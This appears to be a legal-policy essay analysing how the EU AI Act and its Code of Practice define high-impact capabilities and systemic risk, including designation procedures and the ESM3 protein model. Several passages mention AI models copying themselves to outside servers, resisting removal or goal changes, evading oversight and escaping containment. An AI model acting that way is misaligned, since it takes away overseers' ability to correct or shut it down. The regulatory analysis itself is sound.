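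A defender of the moving line could reply that the older model matters less because a criminal would switch to the better one. That is sometimes true, but not if the newer model refuses harmful requests and the older one is free to download with its safeguards removed.

The moving line also lets a company stay outside the tier as its models improve, provided it stays far enough behind the leader. Suppose a company always releases models that score 15 points below the best. When the leader scores 90, the ten-point line is at 80 and the company's model scores 75. When the leader reaches 97, the line moves to 87 and the company's new model scores 82. The new model is outside the tier, although it would have been inside one release earlier. This is a bad result if danger depends on what a model can do rather than where it ranks.

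Hacker and colleagues' other objection is that when progress stalls, the definition becomes "entirely fuzzy" about which models count as most advanced. If five models score 92, 91, 90, 89 and 88, a top-three rule excludes the one that scored 89, although its one-point gap from third place might vanish on a retest. But "entirely" is too strong for a rule that includes every model within a set distance of the top score. A ten-point margin clearly includes all five models, though it produces a larger group.

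In Kumar and Manning's data, the largest training run of 2023 used about 5 × 10^25 operations, and the largest of 2024 used slightly less, an estimated 3.8 × 10^25. While the largest run did not grow, other models caught up. The number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run rose from 11 in 2023 to an estimated 31 in 2024.

Test scores can also level off while models are still improving. Once several models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores bunch together even if their abilities differ. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose replacing a test when the top three models score within one percentage point of its maximum.

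Carey argues more generally that the Act's thresholds, though designed to be forward-looking, remain "permanently anchored in the past", since regulators can revise them only after seeing newer models. This is true, but it does little harm in the important case of a model that exceeds every existing record. Such a model exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, so it qualifies at once, however old the records are. The harm is greater when a new model is dangerous in a way that no earlier test measured, because there is no record to exceed and the model's other scores may be unremarkable.

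### The case for a relative standard

The strongest practical argument for a relative definition is that it does not need to be rewritten as technology advances. "The most advanced models" refers to a different group in 2026 than it did in 2023, and the change required no vote in Parliament. The compute figure in Article 51(2) reflects the technology of 2023, and in April Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it within months. A relative definition therefore suits a regulator that is slow to update its numbers, provided that someone has specified how to identify the most advanced models.

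A relative standard can also keep the number of models manageable. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models each kind of rule would cover. They projected the total computing power available for AI, estimated how much would go to training, and divided that amount among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In their median forecast, the total number of models above 10^25 operations rises from 45 at the end of 2025 to 165 (90% range 103 to 306) at the end of 2028, with about 48 of those added in 2028. The number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run stays steady at 14 to 16 a year.

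That steadiness calls for some caution because it comes partly from the method. Kumar and Manning assume that developers will keep dividing compute between large and small models much as they did before. If the pattern around the leader stays the same, so does the number of models near it. The historical counts varied more, from 7 in 2020 to 19 in 2021 and 11 in 2023, and the forecast range for 2028 is 7 to 35. Even so, the historical counts show no steady rise, whereas the number of models above any fixed threshold can only increase.

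A group of that size is easier for the AI Office to supervise than one of 165. Keeping the group small also spares smaller companies from costly duties designed for the leading developers. Hacker and colleagues accept this as a legitimate policy aim, but they object to presenting the choice as a finding about where systemic risk can arise. Kumar and Manning say the merits of a relative threshold depend partly on whether a model's danger comes from its absolute scale or from its position relative to the leaders.

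A model's position relative to other models does matter for one kind of danger, that of unexpected capabilities. The governments at Bletchley worried about frontier models partly because people don't yet fully understand their capabilities and so can't easily predict them. A model that can do what no earlier model could is the most likely to surprise its developer, and regulators will learn more from evaluating it thoroughly than from testing a familiar model again. After a year of public use, much of that uncertainty may have gone.

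This argument supports a moving threshold for the duty to evaluate models. It is much less convincing for the duties to reduce known risks and to protect the model against theft, because a dangerous ability remains dangerous after competitors acquire it. Article 55 attaches all these duties to the same classification, so a provider whose model loses that classification is released from all of them at once.

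## Which risks count as specific to high-impact capabilities

Providers of upper-tier models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, which Article 3(65) limits to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Suppose one chatbot steers girls away from engineering degrees and another helps an amateur grow a virus. Both could do harm across Europe, but whether their providers have to look for these dangers depends largely on what "specific to" means.

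### Three meanings of "specific to"

Hacker and colleagues find at least three ways to read "specific to high-impact capabilities". Under the narrowest, the category reading, a risk counts only if leading models alone carry that kind of risk. Older models already pose some risk of supporting cyberattacks, disinformation and bioterrorism, so this reading would exclude most of the dangers people associate with advanced AI.

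A level reading instead compares how much risk each model carries. An older model might save someone planning a poisoning an hour of library research, while the newest one corrects the mistakes that would have made the attempt fail. Both models carry a chemical risk, but the newest carries much more, and on this reading that difference makes the risk specific to high-impact capabilities.

The shared-ability reading, which is the widest, requires only that a risk come from abilities that the most advanced models have, such as writing text or generating images, even if weaker models have them too. Hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and large-scale discrimination could then be systemic risks, because both can arise whenever people rely on what a model writes.

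Hacker and colleagues would like the Act to be more open but conclude that the level reading prevails. The Act defines risk in terms of probability and severity, which are both matters of degree, so it makes sense to ask how much of a risk a model carries. Recital 110 also describes systemic risks as increasing with model capabilities, which fits a gradual scale better than a list of categories.

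Their three arguments against the shared-ability reading vary in quality. They point out that the Code of Practice defines model capabilities narrowly, with entries such as cyber offence, but the same list includes using tools and processing several kinds of input, which many ordinary models can do. They also cite two paragraphs of the guidelines in which the European Commission explains that a provider can rule out systemic risk by showing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. Those paragraphs don't discuss generic abilities such as writing text.

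The argument from Article 51 is better. That article identifies high-impact capabilities through benchmarks and a threshold of 10^25 operations used in training. This threshold would be a poor way to detect the ability to write text, since the Commission, in its indicative test for general-purpose models, expects models to have that ability at a hundredth of the compute.

The principle of *effet utile* also supports the level reading, because a court that wants each part of the definition to have some practical effect would probably choose it. If a risk could be "specific to" abilities that nearly every model has, the phrase would exclude almost no risks, and on the category reading it would exclude almost all of them.

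### A worked example

The Act defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity but gives no formula. Hacker and colleagues multiply the two, which gives the expected harm. Suppose a regulator compares the newest model with an older one that has the same number of users, and estimates three risks for the coming year. The figures are invented, and putting a price on discrimination is a simplification.

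| Risk | Harm if it happens | Probability, older model | Probability, newest model | Expected harm, older model | Expected harm, newest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model helps someone carry out a biological attack | €100 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | €1 million | €10 million |
| The model gives worse advice to one ethnic group | €200 million | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | €100 million | €100 million |
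| The model copies itself to outside servers and resists removal | €5 billion | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | €0 | €5 million |

On the category reading, only self-copying is a systemic risk. A biological attack does not qualify because the older model also carries some risk of one. On the level reading, a biological attack qualifies too, because the risk is ten times as great with the newest model. On the shared-ability reading, all three risks can qualify, because the newest model has the abilities that produce them.

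The level reading therefore leaves out the largest expected harm in the table. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that a risk that is roughly equal in more and less advanced models doesn't count "even if the risk level itself is high in absolute terms". They regard this as a fault in the Act and give real cases of severe harm from models well behind the frontier, including image generators that people use to make fake nude pictures of others.

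The level reading also leaves open whether to measure an increase in risk as a ratio or as a difference. Hacker and colleagues require a "significant marginal risk increase" but don't specify which measure to use. Suppose that expected losses from fraud are €400 million with the older model and €480 million with the newest. That is an increase of only a fifth, compared with the tenfold increase in biological risk. In euros, though, fraud has risen by €80 million and biological risk by €9 million.

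The choice of the older model also matters. If the regulator compares the newest model with one from six months earlier, whose expected biological harm is €8 million, the increase is only 25% and may no longer seem significant. A provider that wants a short list of risks therefore has a reason to choose a recent model for the comparison, while a regulator that wants a long list has a reason to choose an old one. Article 3(64) doesn't name the most advanced models, nor does Article 3(65) name the less advanced ones.

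A risk can also stop counting as specific to high-impact capabilities over time. Suppose that a mid-ranking model that anyone can download for free reaches the same €10 million of expected biological harm. The risk is then no longer specific to the most advanced models, so even the provider of the best model could argue that it has no duty to assess the risk. The duty has weakened even though the public is in more danger than before. A defender of the definition could reply that restricting the best model now achieves little, because a criminal can use the free one. That may be right for a determined criminal with technical skill, but it is less convincing for the many people who use whichever chatbot is already on their phone.

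Finally, the comparison should use models without their safeguards. Otherwise a leading model that refuses dangerous requests could appear less risky than an older one that answers them. The Commission takes this approach to classification in its guidelines and will not exclude a model because of mitigations the provider has made or planned.

### Impact on the Union market

A systemic risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either through the models' reach or through harm to interests such as health, safety and fundamental rights. This condition matters for harms to dignity or equality that cost nobody much money, but it makes little difference to catastrophes. An epidemic that began with a model's help, for example, would close shops and borders, so it would affect the market on any interpretation.

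Hacker and colleagues consider a narrow interpretation, under which only economic or commercial effects count. This would fit the Act's origins. The EU adopted its rules on general-purpose models under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to harmonise national laws to support the internal market. Much of the Act also follows the pattern of product-safety law. But the narrow interpretation would make it hard to cover discrimination, false information that damages a person's reputation, or the environmental cost of AI's energy use, except where these appear in market figures.

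They prefer a broad interpretation, in which fundamental rights are part of the Union market. In this sense, a market is a legal creation with rules about how participants may treat one another, so a large-scale violation of those rules is itself an impact on the market. In support, they note that the Act's stated aims include protecting fundamental rights and that it covers many activities that aren't commercial transactions. They concede that the wording isn't conclusive, because "due to" suggests that harm to rights must cause some further effect on the market.

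Hacker and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act also rests on Article 114 but has no such condition. The treaty therefore didn't force the legislature to add one. This also counts against the broad interpretation, because it shows that the legislature was able to leave the condition out. Annex XIII gives the narrow interpretation some further support, since it presumes a high market impact based on the number of registered business users, which is a commercial measure.

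Recital 110 supports the broad interpretation. It lists negative effects on democratic processes and the dissemination of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among systemic risks, without requiring proof of an effect on trade. Discriminatory content would be an odd example if it counted only when it affected trade. The European Commission doesn't resolve the dispute in its FAQ, where it treats the compute threshold as a sign that a model could significantly affect the Union market and then repeats the causes listed in Article 3(65).

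A separate difficulty is the overlap between "high-impact" and "significant impact", which Karathanasis criticises. According to Chair AI Regulation, he finds that this overlap allows two interpretations of systemic risk.

"High-impact" describes a model's capabilities, while "significant impact" describes consequences. Under Article 3(64), having high-impact capabilities means only that a model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones, so a brilliant model with 200 users qualifies even though it has hardly any impact. A mediocre model with 50 million users may have a significant impact without having high-impact capabilities. Using the term "leading capabilities" in the Act would have avoided much of the confusion, but Karathanasis would still be right that nothing in the definition indicates how large a significant impact is.

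He also assessed a draft of the Code's list of risks against five factors: market impact, societal impact, both together, propagation, and dependence on context. Separating market impact from societal impact makes sense only if a risk can have one without the other. On the broad interpretation that Hacker and colleagues prefer, a serious societal impact would probably always affect the market.

### What Appendix 1 of the Code contains

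*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the definition into a procedure for the companies that sign it. Under Measure 2.1, a provider must list risks that could stem from its model and be systemic, analyse their nature and sources, and decide which of them are systemic. It then adds four risks that the Code names in advance. For every risk on this list, the provider must write scenarios, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable.

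Appendix 1 supplies the material for both steps. The full text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

| Part of Appendix 1 | Contents | Relation to Article 3(65) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Types of risk | Risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole | Same five interests, with added examples |
| Essential characteristics | Specific to high-impact capabilities; significant impact on the Union market; can spread at scale along the value chain | Same three conditions |
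| Contributing characteristics | Grows with capability; grows with reach; develops quickly; sets off other risks; is hard to reverse; needs few people to trigger it | Mostly new |
| Sources of risk | 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other factors | New |
| Specified risks | Four named risks | New |

The examples of the five types include major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to the environment and to animals, concentration of power, and sexual images of children or of adults who haven't consented. Providers have to draw on these examples when they compile their lists.

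The section on sources separates what a model can do from what it tends to do (its propensities). Some of the listed capabilities are plainly dangerous, such as evading human oversight, self-replicating or helping to acquire weapons. Others are useful skills that could make a danger worse, such as long-term planning, learning new tasks and controlling physical systems. One entry covers capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". The propensities include discriminatory bias, hallucination and resisting changes to its goals. The remaining factors concern a model's surroundings, such as how many people use it and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

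The four specified risks are these:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks come from a model that helps people carry out attacks or cause accidents with such materials. The risk includes making these acts much easier for malicious people, or making the results much worse.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and a model that improves itself.
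- Cyber offence covers large and sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model might find weaknesses in software automatically and write the code to exploit them.
- Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The concern is greatest where a model persuades people over a long conversation and they don't notice.

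### Whether the list adds to the definition

Appendix 1 partly adds to the definitions in Articles 3(64) and 3(65) and partly repeats them. A safety engineer who had never seen those articles could use Appendix 1 to start work on the four specified risks. She could test whether a model finds weaknesses in software or helps a novice with a pathogen without knowing which models are the most advanced. But she could make no progress with the essential characteristics, because the entry on specificity refers to "high-impact capabilities pursuant to Article 3(65) and Article 3(64)" without explaining them.

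The four risks therefore have independent content, but the general test for all other risks restates the statutory formula. According to the appendix, the drafters chose the four by considering the types, nature and sources of risk together with "international approaches", which the Act itself calls for in Article 56(1) and Recital 110. Governments and AI companies were already worried about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the drafters could take these risks from that discussion without first ranking any models.

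The contributing characteristics are of limited help. They are features that make a risk worse, such as speed and irreversibility, and a provider can judge them without a ranking. However, the Code gives them no weights, and a risk with all six must still meet the three essential conditions.

One contributing characteristic, capability-dependence, is also hard to reconcile with the level reading. A risk is "capability-dependent" if it increases with model capabilities or may emerge at the frontier, which is very close to what "specific to high-impact capabilities" means on the level reading. Yet the Code makes specificity essential and capability-dependence only contributing. Either the drafters had a stricter idea of specificity in mind, or they listed nearly the same property twice. The descriptions of the specified risks suggest the latter, because "significantly lowering the barriers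 to entry" for malicious actors and "significantly enhancing" persuasion are comparisons of degree.

The formula can also affect disputes about the four risks. When the meaning of Appendix 1 is in doubt, Samwald and colleagues direct signatories to interpret it in good faith and in light of the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk. The glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation. If a provider's model is no better at cyberattacks than older models are, Measure 2.1 still requires the provider to identify cyber offence as a systemic risk, since the measure has no exception for such a model. The provider could reply that cyber offence by its model isn't a systemic risk under the Act. The argument is weak while the best models are clearly ahead in cyber offence, but it would become stronger if weaker models caught up.

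### Discrimination and other fundamental-rights harms

Fundamental rights appear among the types and sources of risk but not as a specified risk, though the description of harmful manipulation mentions them in passing. Hacker and colleagues call this a significant gap because large-scale discrimination or false information could threaten democratic institutions as seriously as some of the listed risks do. A draft of the Code included discrimination in its taxonomy, according to Chair AI Regulation's summary of Karathanasis.

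A provider must consider discrimination at first, because non-discrimination is one of the examples it must draw on when compiling its initial list. In the next step, it examines each risk for the essential characteristics and may conclude that its model discriminates no more than older models do. On the level reading, this would be a good legal reason to remove discrimination from the list. The provider would then have followed the procedure correctly and would not have to assess discrimination further under this part of the Code. Hacker and colleagues expect providers and the AI Office to concentrate on the four specified risks in practice.

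Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, explain how small influences from a biased model could add up to matter across a society, even if the model's capabilities are unremarkable. A model might lean against AI regulation whenever someone raises the subject, repeat gender stereotypes in stories, apply American customs everywhere or mislead people about climate change. If such a bias changes the mind of one user in 10,000, it will probably change nobody's mind among 5,000 users, but it will change about 5,000 minds among 50 million users, even though the model is equally capable in both cases.

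They also compare the probability and severity of the two kinds of danger. Experts disagree about how likely advanced models are to cause a catastrophe and how bad it would be. Wide use of a biased model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but the authors consider its harms almost certain to be happening already. These harms come from ordinary use, so tests for malicious misuse will tend to miss them. Under Article 3(2), a near-certain moderate harm can be as great a risk as an unlikely disaster, which is why discrimination was the largest risk in the invented table.

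Recital 110 gives this argument some support, because it describes systemic risks as increasing with model capabilities "and model reach". Hacker and colleagues base the level reading on the first half of that phrase, but the second half applies to a popular model whatever its rank. Article 3(65) still requires even a risk that spreads through reach to be specific to high-impact capabilities. If the newest model does more damage through bias only because more people use it, the extra damage comes from its popularity rather than its capabilities.

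In some cases, though, discrimination may increase with capability, and the level reading would then cover it. A more capable model might infer people's religion from their writing, or a company might trust it with decisions that the company would never have left to an older model. A provider would have to investigate whether this happens, so it shouldn't exclude the risk merely because older models were biased too.

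The European Commission has given fundamental rights more weight than the Code's list does. In a published Q&A, it gives "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" as an example of systemic risk, alongside chemical and biological weapons. It adds that some models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach. The answers aren't binding, but a provider that drops discrimination at an early stage would have to explain why it disagrees with its regulator's example.

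The chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the chapter gave a legal reason for a narrow approach. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, they call specificity to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. They also asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities", and mentioned difficult trade-offs and legal constraints.

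That is a respectable reason, because independent experts had no power to rewrite Article 3(65), and a list that ignored the word "specific" would have invited challenges from providers. Cost was another consideration. Hacker and colleagues report that the negotiators argued over whether to concentrate on extreme risks or give equal attention to harms more likely to occur now, and that the wider approach would have made providers' costs harder to calculate. However, the statement doesn't mention discrimination, so it doesn't explain why the drafters thought that harmful manipulation, which older models are also capable of, is specific to high-impact capabilities and discrimination is not.

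### The provider's part in defining its risks

The provider makes the initial judgement about which risks it has to assess beyond the four specified ones, and it has an obvious incentive to exclude them. According to Chair AI Regulation's account, Karathanasis fears that a provider might deny that a serious risk is "systemic" or that it fits any category in the taxonomy. The final Code largely prevents the second kind of denial for the four specified risks. For other risks, a provider can defend a decision to exclude them by citing the unresolved questions about ratios, comparison models and the Union market.

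Providers still have discretion after the list is complete. They write their own criteria for when a systemic risk is acceptable, although they must justify them and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework that contains them. They can also reduce their work by treating a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which they choose themselves and which is usually one of their own. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, and the provider must know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. The provider can then skip independent external testing for that risk.

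This comparison is at least workable because it specifies which model to compare against, unlike Article 3(64), and a regulator can check the scores. The AI Office could make the level reading more precise with a similar rule, by naming an older model for each risk and requiring all providers to measure the increase from that model.

No such common baseline exists even for biological risk, the best-studied danger. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate these risks. They use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the AI Office has difficulty comparing their results. If one provider compares its model with a person using a search engine and another with a person using last year's chatbot, their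 figures won't show which model adds more risk, or whether the risk is markedly higher in the leading models than in the rest.

The objection extends to the meaning of safety. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the Office enforces definitions it has little power over, because "frontier" and "safe" still depend partly on the companies' own criteria. A company decides what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and it doesn't have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would reveal these choices but leave them to the companies. This would help the Office find a provider that had ruled out a risk for a poor reason, but it wouldn't establish the correct reading of "specific to".

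It makes sense to give providers some of this work because they know their models best and may notice a danger that no official thought of when the Code was drafted. A closed list would miss such a danger. Measure 2.1 also provides for some outside input by requiring signatories to take account of relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The weakness is that signatories have to consider this information but don't have to act on it.

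The Commission has begun to publish studies on how to interpret the Code, but the one it released in October 2026 covers Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. No comparable study of Measure 2.1 appears to have come out by early December. The October study's methods of interpretation would suit Measure 2.1 well, as would a checklist for providers like the one it contains.

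The scientific panel's work gives some indication of the Commission's priorities. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) reports that on 23 November the panel discussed its initial work on evaluations and on cyber risk, chemical and biological dangers, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks". Its members had already contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke out of containment. The areas of risk the panel discussed are those on the Code's list, plus socio-technical risks. The notice doesn't define this term, but bias in widely used models would be a natural candidate. If the panel published findings on such bias, signatories would have to consider them when compiling their lists, though they could still conclude that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities.

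## Whether a highly capable model is automatically a risky one

Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, but this doesn't mean that every model with those capabilities carries a systemic risk. Whether the Act treats every leading model as risky depends on Articles 51 and 52, which govern how a model is classified as having systemic risk and how its provider can get that classification removed.

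### From the compute estimate to the decision

The procedure usually starts before the model exists. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects a provider to estimate training compute before the main training run, since the provider has to reserve the hardware in advance. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 operations, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. It must give the estimate to two significant digits and explain its method. A provider with a lower estimate must keep monitoring its compute and notify the Commission if the total later passes the threshold.

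The current wording of Article 52, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the provider argue with its notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its objections and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts them, the model leaves the systemic-risk tier. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially or its information proves badly incomplete or wrong, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

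The Commission can also designate a model without a notification, either because the provider broke the duty to notify or because the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. In the second case, it can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel.

| Route into the tier | When the extra duties begin | How Article 52 lets the provider contest it |
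| --- | --- | --- |
| Notification | When the model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a) | Arguments submitted with the notification |
| Designation after a failure to notify | Backdated to when the model met that condition | No reassessment |
| Designation for equivalence | When the Commission informs the provider | A request for reassessment after six months |

A request for reassessment needs new reasons, so a provider that only thinks the Commission was wrong to designate its model would have to go to court instead. The Commission may also decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

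Article 52(1) requires notification whenever a model has high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute. But until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, it recognises only two triggers: passing the compute threshold, and modifying a model with high-impact capabilities heavily enough to pass a separate compute threshold.

If a company trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations and finds that it equals the leading models on every public test, then under the Act's wording the model has high-impact capabilities and the company has the extra duties. Under the guidelines, however, the company has nothing to notify, because for now only a compute figure triggers the procedure. The Commission could still designate the model, but it would have to learn about it some other way.

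### Two readings of Article 51

Read literally, Article 51(1) makes capability sufficient, because a model "shall" enter the systemic-risk tier if it meets "any" of the listed conditions, and one of them is having high-impact capabilities. This reading makes practical sense. The duties in Article 55 exist partly to find out whether a model is dangerous, and it would be odd to require proof of the danger before anyone had to look for it.

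Hacker and colleagues interpret the article by its aim and its place in the Act (a purposive reading) and conclude that a model must also exhibit systemic risk. If capability were enough, they argue, a leading model would count as systemically risky even if "near-perfect guardrails" kept it from posing any such risk.

Article 52 supports them better than their own example does. Its second paragraph covers a model that meets the capability condition but presents no systemic risks, and "therefore should not be classified" as having them. This provision would be unnecessary if capability alone determined systemic risk. Under the fourth and fifth paragraphs, the Commission also decides whether a designated model presents systemic risks, which is a different question from how capable it is.

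But Hacker and colleagues don't explain who has to prove the risk. Under Article 52(3), a capable model stays in the tier if its provider can't demonstrate that it presents no systemic risks, and the Commission doesn't have to identify any danger. The articles fit together best if high capability creates a presumption of systemic risk that the provider may try to overturn. This reading gives Article 52(2) a purpose, and the Commission doesn't have to prove a danger before the provider has tested for it.

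The Act is inconsistent about what to presume of a model above the compute threshold. Article 51(2) presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. Recital 111 goes further and presumes that it is a model with systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines use both versions. Their introduction gives the recital's version but cites Article 51(2) for it, while the part on classification quotes the article correctly.

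Whether the presumption is of high-impact capabilities or of systemic risk barely affects which models enter the tier, because a model presumed to have the capabilities enters it either way. But it does affect what a provider has to disprove. The obvious way to rebut a presumption of capability is to show mediocre test scores. If the presumption is of systemic risk, a provider could also concede that the scores are excellent and argue that the model is harmless. The article, which presumes capability, outranks the recital, which presumes systemic risk, but Article 52(2) seems to allow the argument that the model is harmless anyway.

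### What a provider can contest

The rebuttal procedure offers a way to test whether capability and risk are separate. If systemic risk followed from high-impact capabilities by definition, a provider that admitted that its model had them would have no grounds for rebuttal.

The Commission accepts in its guidelines that models with high-impact capabilities "typically" present systemic risks and that there may be exceptions. It explains in detail how to argue that a model lacks these capabilities, but says almost nothing about how to argue that a capable model is safe.

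On capability, the provider should submit the benchmark results it has or expects. A forecast may rest on a scaling analysis, in which a developer trains several small versions of a model, plots their scores against the compute used, and extends the curve to the planned size. The Commission also strongly advises providers to include other information that bears on capability, such as:

- the model's architecture and number of parameters;
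- the amount of training data and how the provider selected and processed it;
- the training techniques;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- the tools it will be able to use and how much text it can process at once.

The provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so a provider with a borderline case should expect to lose. The Commission also compares the model with the leading models at the time of notification, which may be many months before release. A company that expects its next model to equal today's leaders can't easily argue that the leading models will be more capable by the time its own comes out.

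A provider can't use safeguards to contest a model's classification as posing systemic risk, even if it concedes the model's capabilities and argues only about risk. The Commission reasons that a model with mitigations still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. The provider can use the same safeguards to show that it complies with Article 55.

This rules out the example that Hacker and colleagues chose. The Commission's position is stronger, because if good safeguards took a model out of the tier, its provider would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to maintain those safeguards, test them or protect the model's weights from theft. The reason for the exemption could therefore disappear soon after the Commission granted it.

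However, the rule leaves little room for other arguments about risk, because the features that make a powerful model harmless are often ones its provider chose for safety. A company might offer a leading model only to 200 mathematicians and let nobody build products on it. Article 3(65) requires that a systemic risk can spread along the value chain, and harm from this model hardly could. But if the company restricted access to prevent misuse, the restriction is a mitigation and doesn't count. If it restricted access because only mathematicians would pay for the model, the restriction looks more like one of the "specific characteristics" in Article 52(2). The guidelines give no example that helps distinguish the two cases.

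Removing dangerous material from the training data raises a similar problem. The Commission wants information about data selection as evidence of capability. A model may lack knowledge of virology because its developer deleted the virology papers, yet still match the leading models in coding, mathematics and law, and so be among the most advanced. If its provider argues that this lack of knowledge makes the model safe, the Commission could treat the deletion as a mitigation.

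The guidelines also fit Article 52(2) rather awkwardly. As worded, the paragraph applies to providers whose models *do* meet the capability condition, but a provider with poor test scores is arguing that its model never met it. Most of the Commission's guidance therefore addresses an argument that the paragraph doesn't mention. This is understandable, since providers must be able to challenge a presumption somewhere and the Act offers no other procedure. But a provider that admits its model has high-impact capabilities has no indication of what would persuade the Commission that the model is safe, even though it has a right to argue this. The procedure therefore comes close to treating capability as proof of risk, although the definitions don't say that one implies the other.

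### Designation under Annex XIII

Annex XIII contains the criteria for deciding whether a model is equivalent to those with high-impact capabilities. There are seven:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or estimates of it from cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and which tools it can use;
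- its impact on the internal market through its reach, mainly among business users;
- the number of registered end users.

None of these criteria measures harm. A regulator could assess a model on all seven without learning whether it helps people make weapons or discriminates against job applicants. Yet under Article 52(4), the Commission must use them to decide whether a model presents systemic risks. Designation is meant for models that the compute threshold misses, and here too the Commission infers risk from size, capability and reach.

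The annex also assigns no weights to its criteria, as Carey observed, and the result can depend on how they are weighted. Consider a translation model with 300 billion parameters, 8 × 10^24 operations of training compute and ordinary test scores, and an agent with 10 billion parameters that works alone for days and nearly equals the leading models. An official who gives most weight to scale would designate the translation model, while one who gives most weight to evaluations would designate the agent. Either official could defend the choice, because Article 51(1)(b) requires the Commission only to have "regard to" the criteria.

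The Commission could add weights or minimum scores by delegated act. Until it does, a provider below the compute threshold can't calculate whether it is at risk of designation. Going to court might not help much either, because EU judges generally leave complex technical assessments to the Commission unless it has made a manifest error, which is hard to show when the criteria have no weights.

### The case for designating ESM3

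A model may also be dangerous without ranking among the most advanced general-purpose models. Qureshi and colleagues use the example of ESM3, a family of protein-design models, to test how far the Commission's power to designate models extends.

They first assess the danger by dividing a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judging whether access to ESM3 could make each one easier. They find that it could make four easier: designing the agent, learning from test results, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. Earlier mathematical work by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson suggests why this matters even if no step becomes easy. If an attacker has an even chance of completing each of the seven steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing them all is 1 in 128. If a tool raises the chance at four steps to three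 in four, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 25.

The Commission can designate only a general-purpose model, so Qureshi and colleagues first look for signs that ESM3 is one. Other software can easily incorporate it, and under Recital 98 a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as significantly general. The smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. If the Commission accepted this, it could designate ESM3 as a leading model for protein design under Annex XIII, which mentions biological sequences. Qureshi and colleagues consider this the easiest short-term remedy, though they would also like the Commission to revise its guidelines.

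The compute figure in this argument is almost certainly for a different model. Qureshi and colleagues report that the smallest version used 1.07 × 10^24 operations and 771 billion tokens (the small units into which developers divide training data). Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, this gives about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, less than a hundredth of the reported figure. For the largest, with 98 billion parameters, it gives 4.5 × 10^23, and repeated passes over some of the data would explain the remaining gap.

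The paper focuses on the smallest version, which anyone can download. It was trained with 6.5 × 10^21 operations, well short of the 10^23 in the Commission's indicative test for general-purpose models, and it also fails the language part of that test. The version that passes 10^23 is available only through the company's own interface, which filters requests for safety. Neither version comes near the 10^25 operations that would trigger the presumption of high-impact capabilities.

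The paper makes another error, which weakens its own case. It concludes that the guidelines offer no clear way to treat ESM3 as general-purpose, but it overlooks the exception for broadly competent models that fail the indicative test. The Commission could use that exception without revising anything, but it would have to explain why protein design contains a wide range of tasks when, in its own examples, modelling weather or physical systems does not.

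The most serious weakness in Qureshi and colleagues' argument is that they infer capability from risk, which reverses the Act's reasoning. They accept that a designation must rest on high-impact capabilities, and they find these in the help that ESM3 could give an attacker. But helping with a pathogen doesn't show that a model matches the most advanced general-purpose models, as Article 3(64) requires. If the Commission reasoned in the same way, the definitions would be circular, since a model would have high-impact capabilities because it was dangerous, and its danger would be systemic because it was specific to those capabilities.

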